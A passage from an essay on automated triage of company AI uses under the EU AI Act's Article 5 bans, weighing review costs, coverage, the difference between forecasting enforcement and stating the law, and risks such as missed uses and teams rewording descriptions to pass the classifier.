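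Such low thresholds are hard to apply, because the classifier would have to tell a 0.05% risk from a 0.2% risk. To confirm with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of cleared uses are prohibited, lawyers would have to check about 3,000 cleared uses and find none prohibited, but this company has only 1,931. It is more realistic to have the classifier rank the uses by risk and let lawyers work down the list until the budget runs out.

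The same reasoning shows when blocking a use without review makes sense. Blocking a lawful use costs the company the value of that use, $V$, so the expected cost of blocking is $(1-p)V$. A €500 review costs more than a €300 meeting-notes gadget is worth, so the company can drop the gadget if there is any real doubt that it is lawful. For a product worth €2 million, blocking is cheaper than a €500 review only if $p$ exceeds 99.975%.

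Almost any estimate will put an indeterminate use far above the threshold. The formula assumes that the lawyer can discover whether the use is prohibited, but in this case the lawyer can't. The review is still useful if the lawyer suggests a change that makes the use clearly lawful, such as the immediate alert for bus drivers.

### Predicting a decision and stating the law

For an indeterminate use, it isn't obvious what $p$ is the probability of. If the law really leaves the case open, "50% likely to be prohibited" can't describe a hidden legal fact. It usually means that an authority or court would have an even chance of banning the use. (A follower of Dworkin could still read it as doubt about which answer is right.)

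In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that law is only a set of predictions about what courts will do, at least for someone who just wants to avoid penalties. Hart objected that a judge can't see law this way, because a judge has to decide the case and can't do so by predicting the decision. An official at a market surveillance authority is in the same position, so a classifier that forecasts the authority's decisions would be no use to the authority itself.

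A forecast can also be accurate for reasons unrelated to Article 5. Suppose forecasters gave a 5% chance that a Hungarian authority would act against the police for identifying Pride marchers. They might be right because of politics or a lack of staff. A lawyer who concluded that the practice was "95% lawful" would misstate the law, and the marchers could still win in court. The forecast would also differ in another EU country, although Article 5 is the same there.

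If $M$ consists mainly of fines, the threshold depends on a forecast of enforcement. In a country with an inactive authority, the expected fines for a prohibited use are close to zero, so a company that counts only fines would conclude that it should go ahead. Companies should therefore include the harm to the people affected in $M$, and treat a use that the law plainly bans as banned whatever the forecast is.

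The classifier should therefore report whether the law is unsettled separately from its prediction of what an authority would decide. For the driving course, it might report that the law is unsettled, give both readings of "safety reasons", and then add which reading an authority seems more likely to adopt. With almost no decisions under Article 5, nobody can yet check whether such predictions are accurate.

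### The case for automated triage

At 20 minutes per use, triage would cut lawyers' review time from 667 hours for all 2,000 uses to 23 hours for the 69 flagged ones. In a test of automated screening for answers to legal questions, *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) estimated that screening would cut human review from just under eight hours to a little over five. The answers that passed the screen scored 0.96 out of 1 for correctness when people checked them. A thorough assessment of compliance with the high-risk duties takes far more time and money than a first look at the bans. Marino and colleagues cite older estimates of up to two and a half days and €7,500 per system.

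The stronger argument for automated triage is coverage. Few companies would pay for 667 hours of legal review, so without triage, lawyers would realistically see only the uses somebody happens to send them. If they picked 69 of the 2,000 uses at random, they would find a prohibited one only about a third of the time, whereas the classifier gives them nine. It also returns a result within seconds, so a team can check a use before spending months building something unlawful.

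Nobody picks uses at random, since employees tend to ask about the ones that worry them. A company should keep letting them ask, alongside using the classifier, but employees don't ask about uses they wrongly think are harmless.

### The case against

Tao and colleagues conclude that relying on the current public checkers may create a "false sense of compliance", and that a wrong first answer can carry over into a system's documentation, safeguards and deployment. In the example, the one missed use is now recorded as cleared, which may stop an uneasy engineer from raising it.

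The company can audit cleared uses, but a random check of 100 of the 1,931 would find the missed one only about 5% of the time. It would do better to check every cleared use that involves employees, pupils, faces or voices, where several of the bans are most likely to apply. It should also replace the word "cleared" with "no ban found on this description", though people may soon read both labels the same way.

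False alarms also create a risk, because lawyers who find 60 of 69 flags groundless may start to skim. Adding a few invented prohibited uses to their queue would show whether they still notice them.

The most serious objection is that people will learn to write descriptions that pass. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of prohibited uses, so it misses one in ten on average. If the teams behind four of those ten learn to write "engagement" instead of "emotion", and the classifier catches only one of the four but still 90% of the other six, it will miss 3.6 on average. Its benchmark score will stay the same because the benchmark's descriptions haven't changed. Some teams will reword their descriptions dishonestly, but others will just copy wording that worked before.

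People can mislead lawyers as well as classifiers, but a lawyer can ask to see the product, and a classifier that reads only the form can't. The company can narrow this gap by having the form ask for evidence, such as a screenshot of what managers see or a list of the data fields. It can also keep every earlier draft, so that a reviewer notices when the word "emotion" disappears between two submissions, and make a named person responsible for the description. Nobody seems to have tested how much these measures help with the AI Act. A company could test them by asking some of its staff to try to get a prohibited use past the classifier and counting how many succeed.
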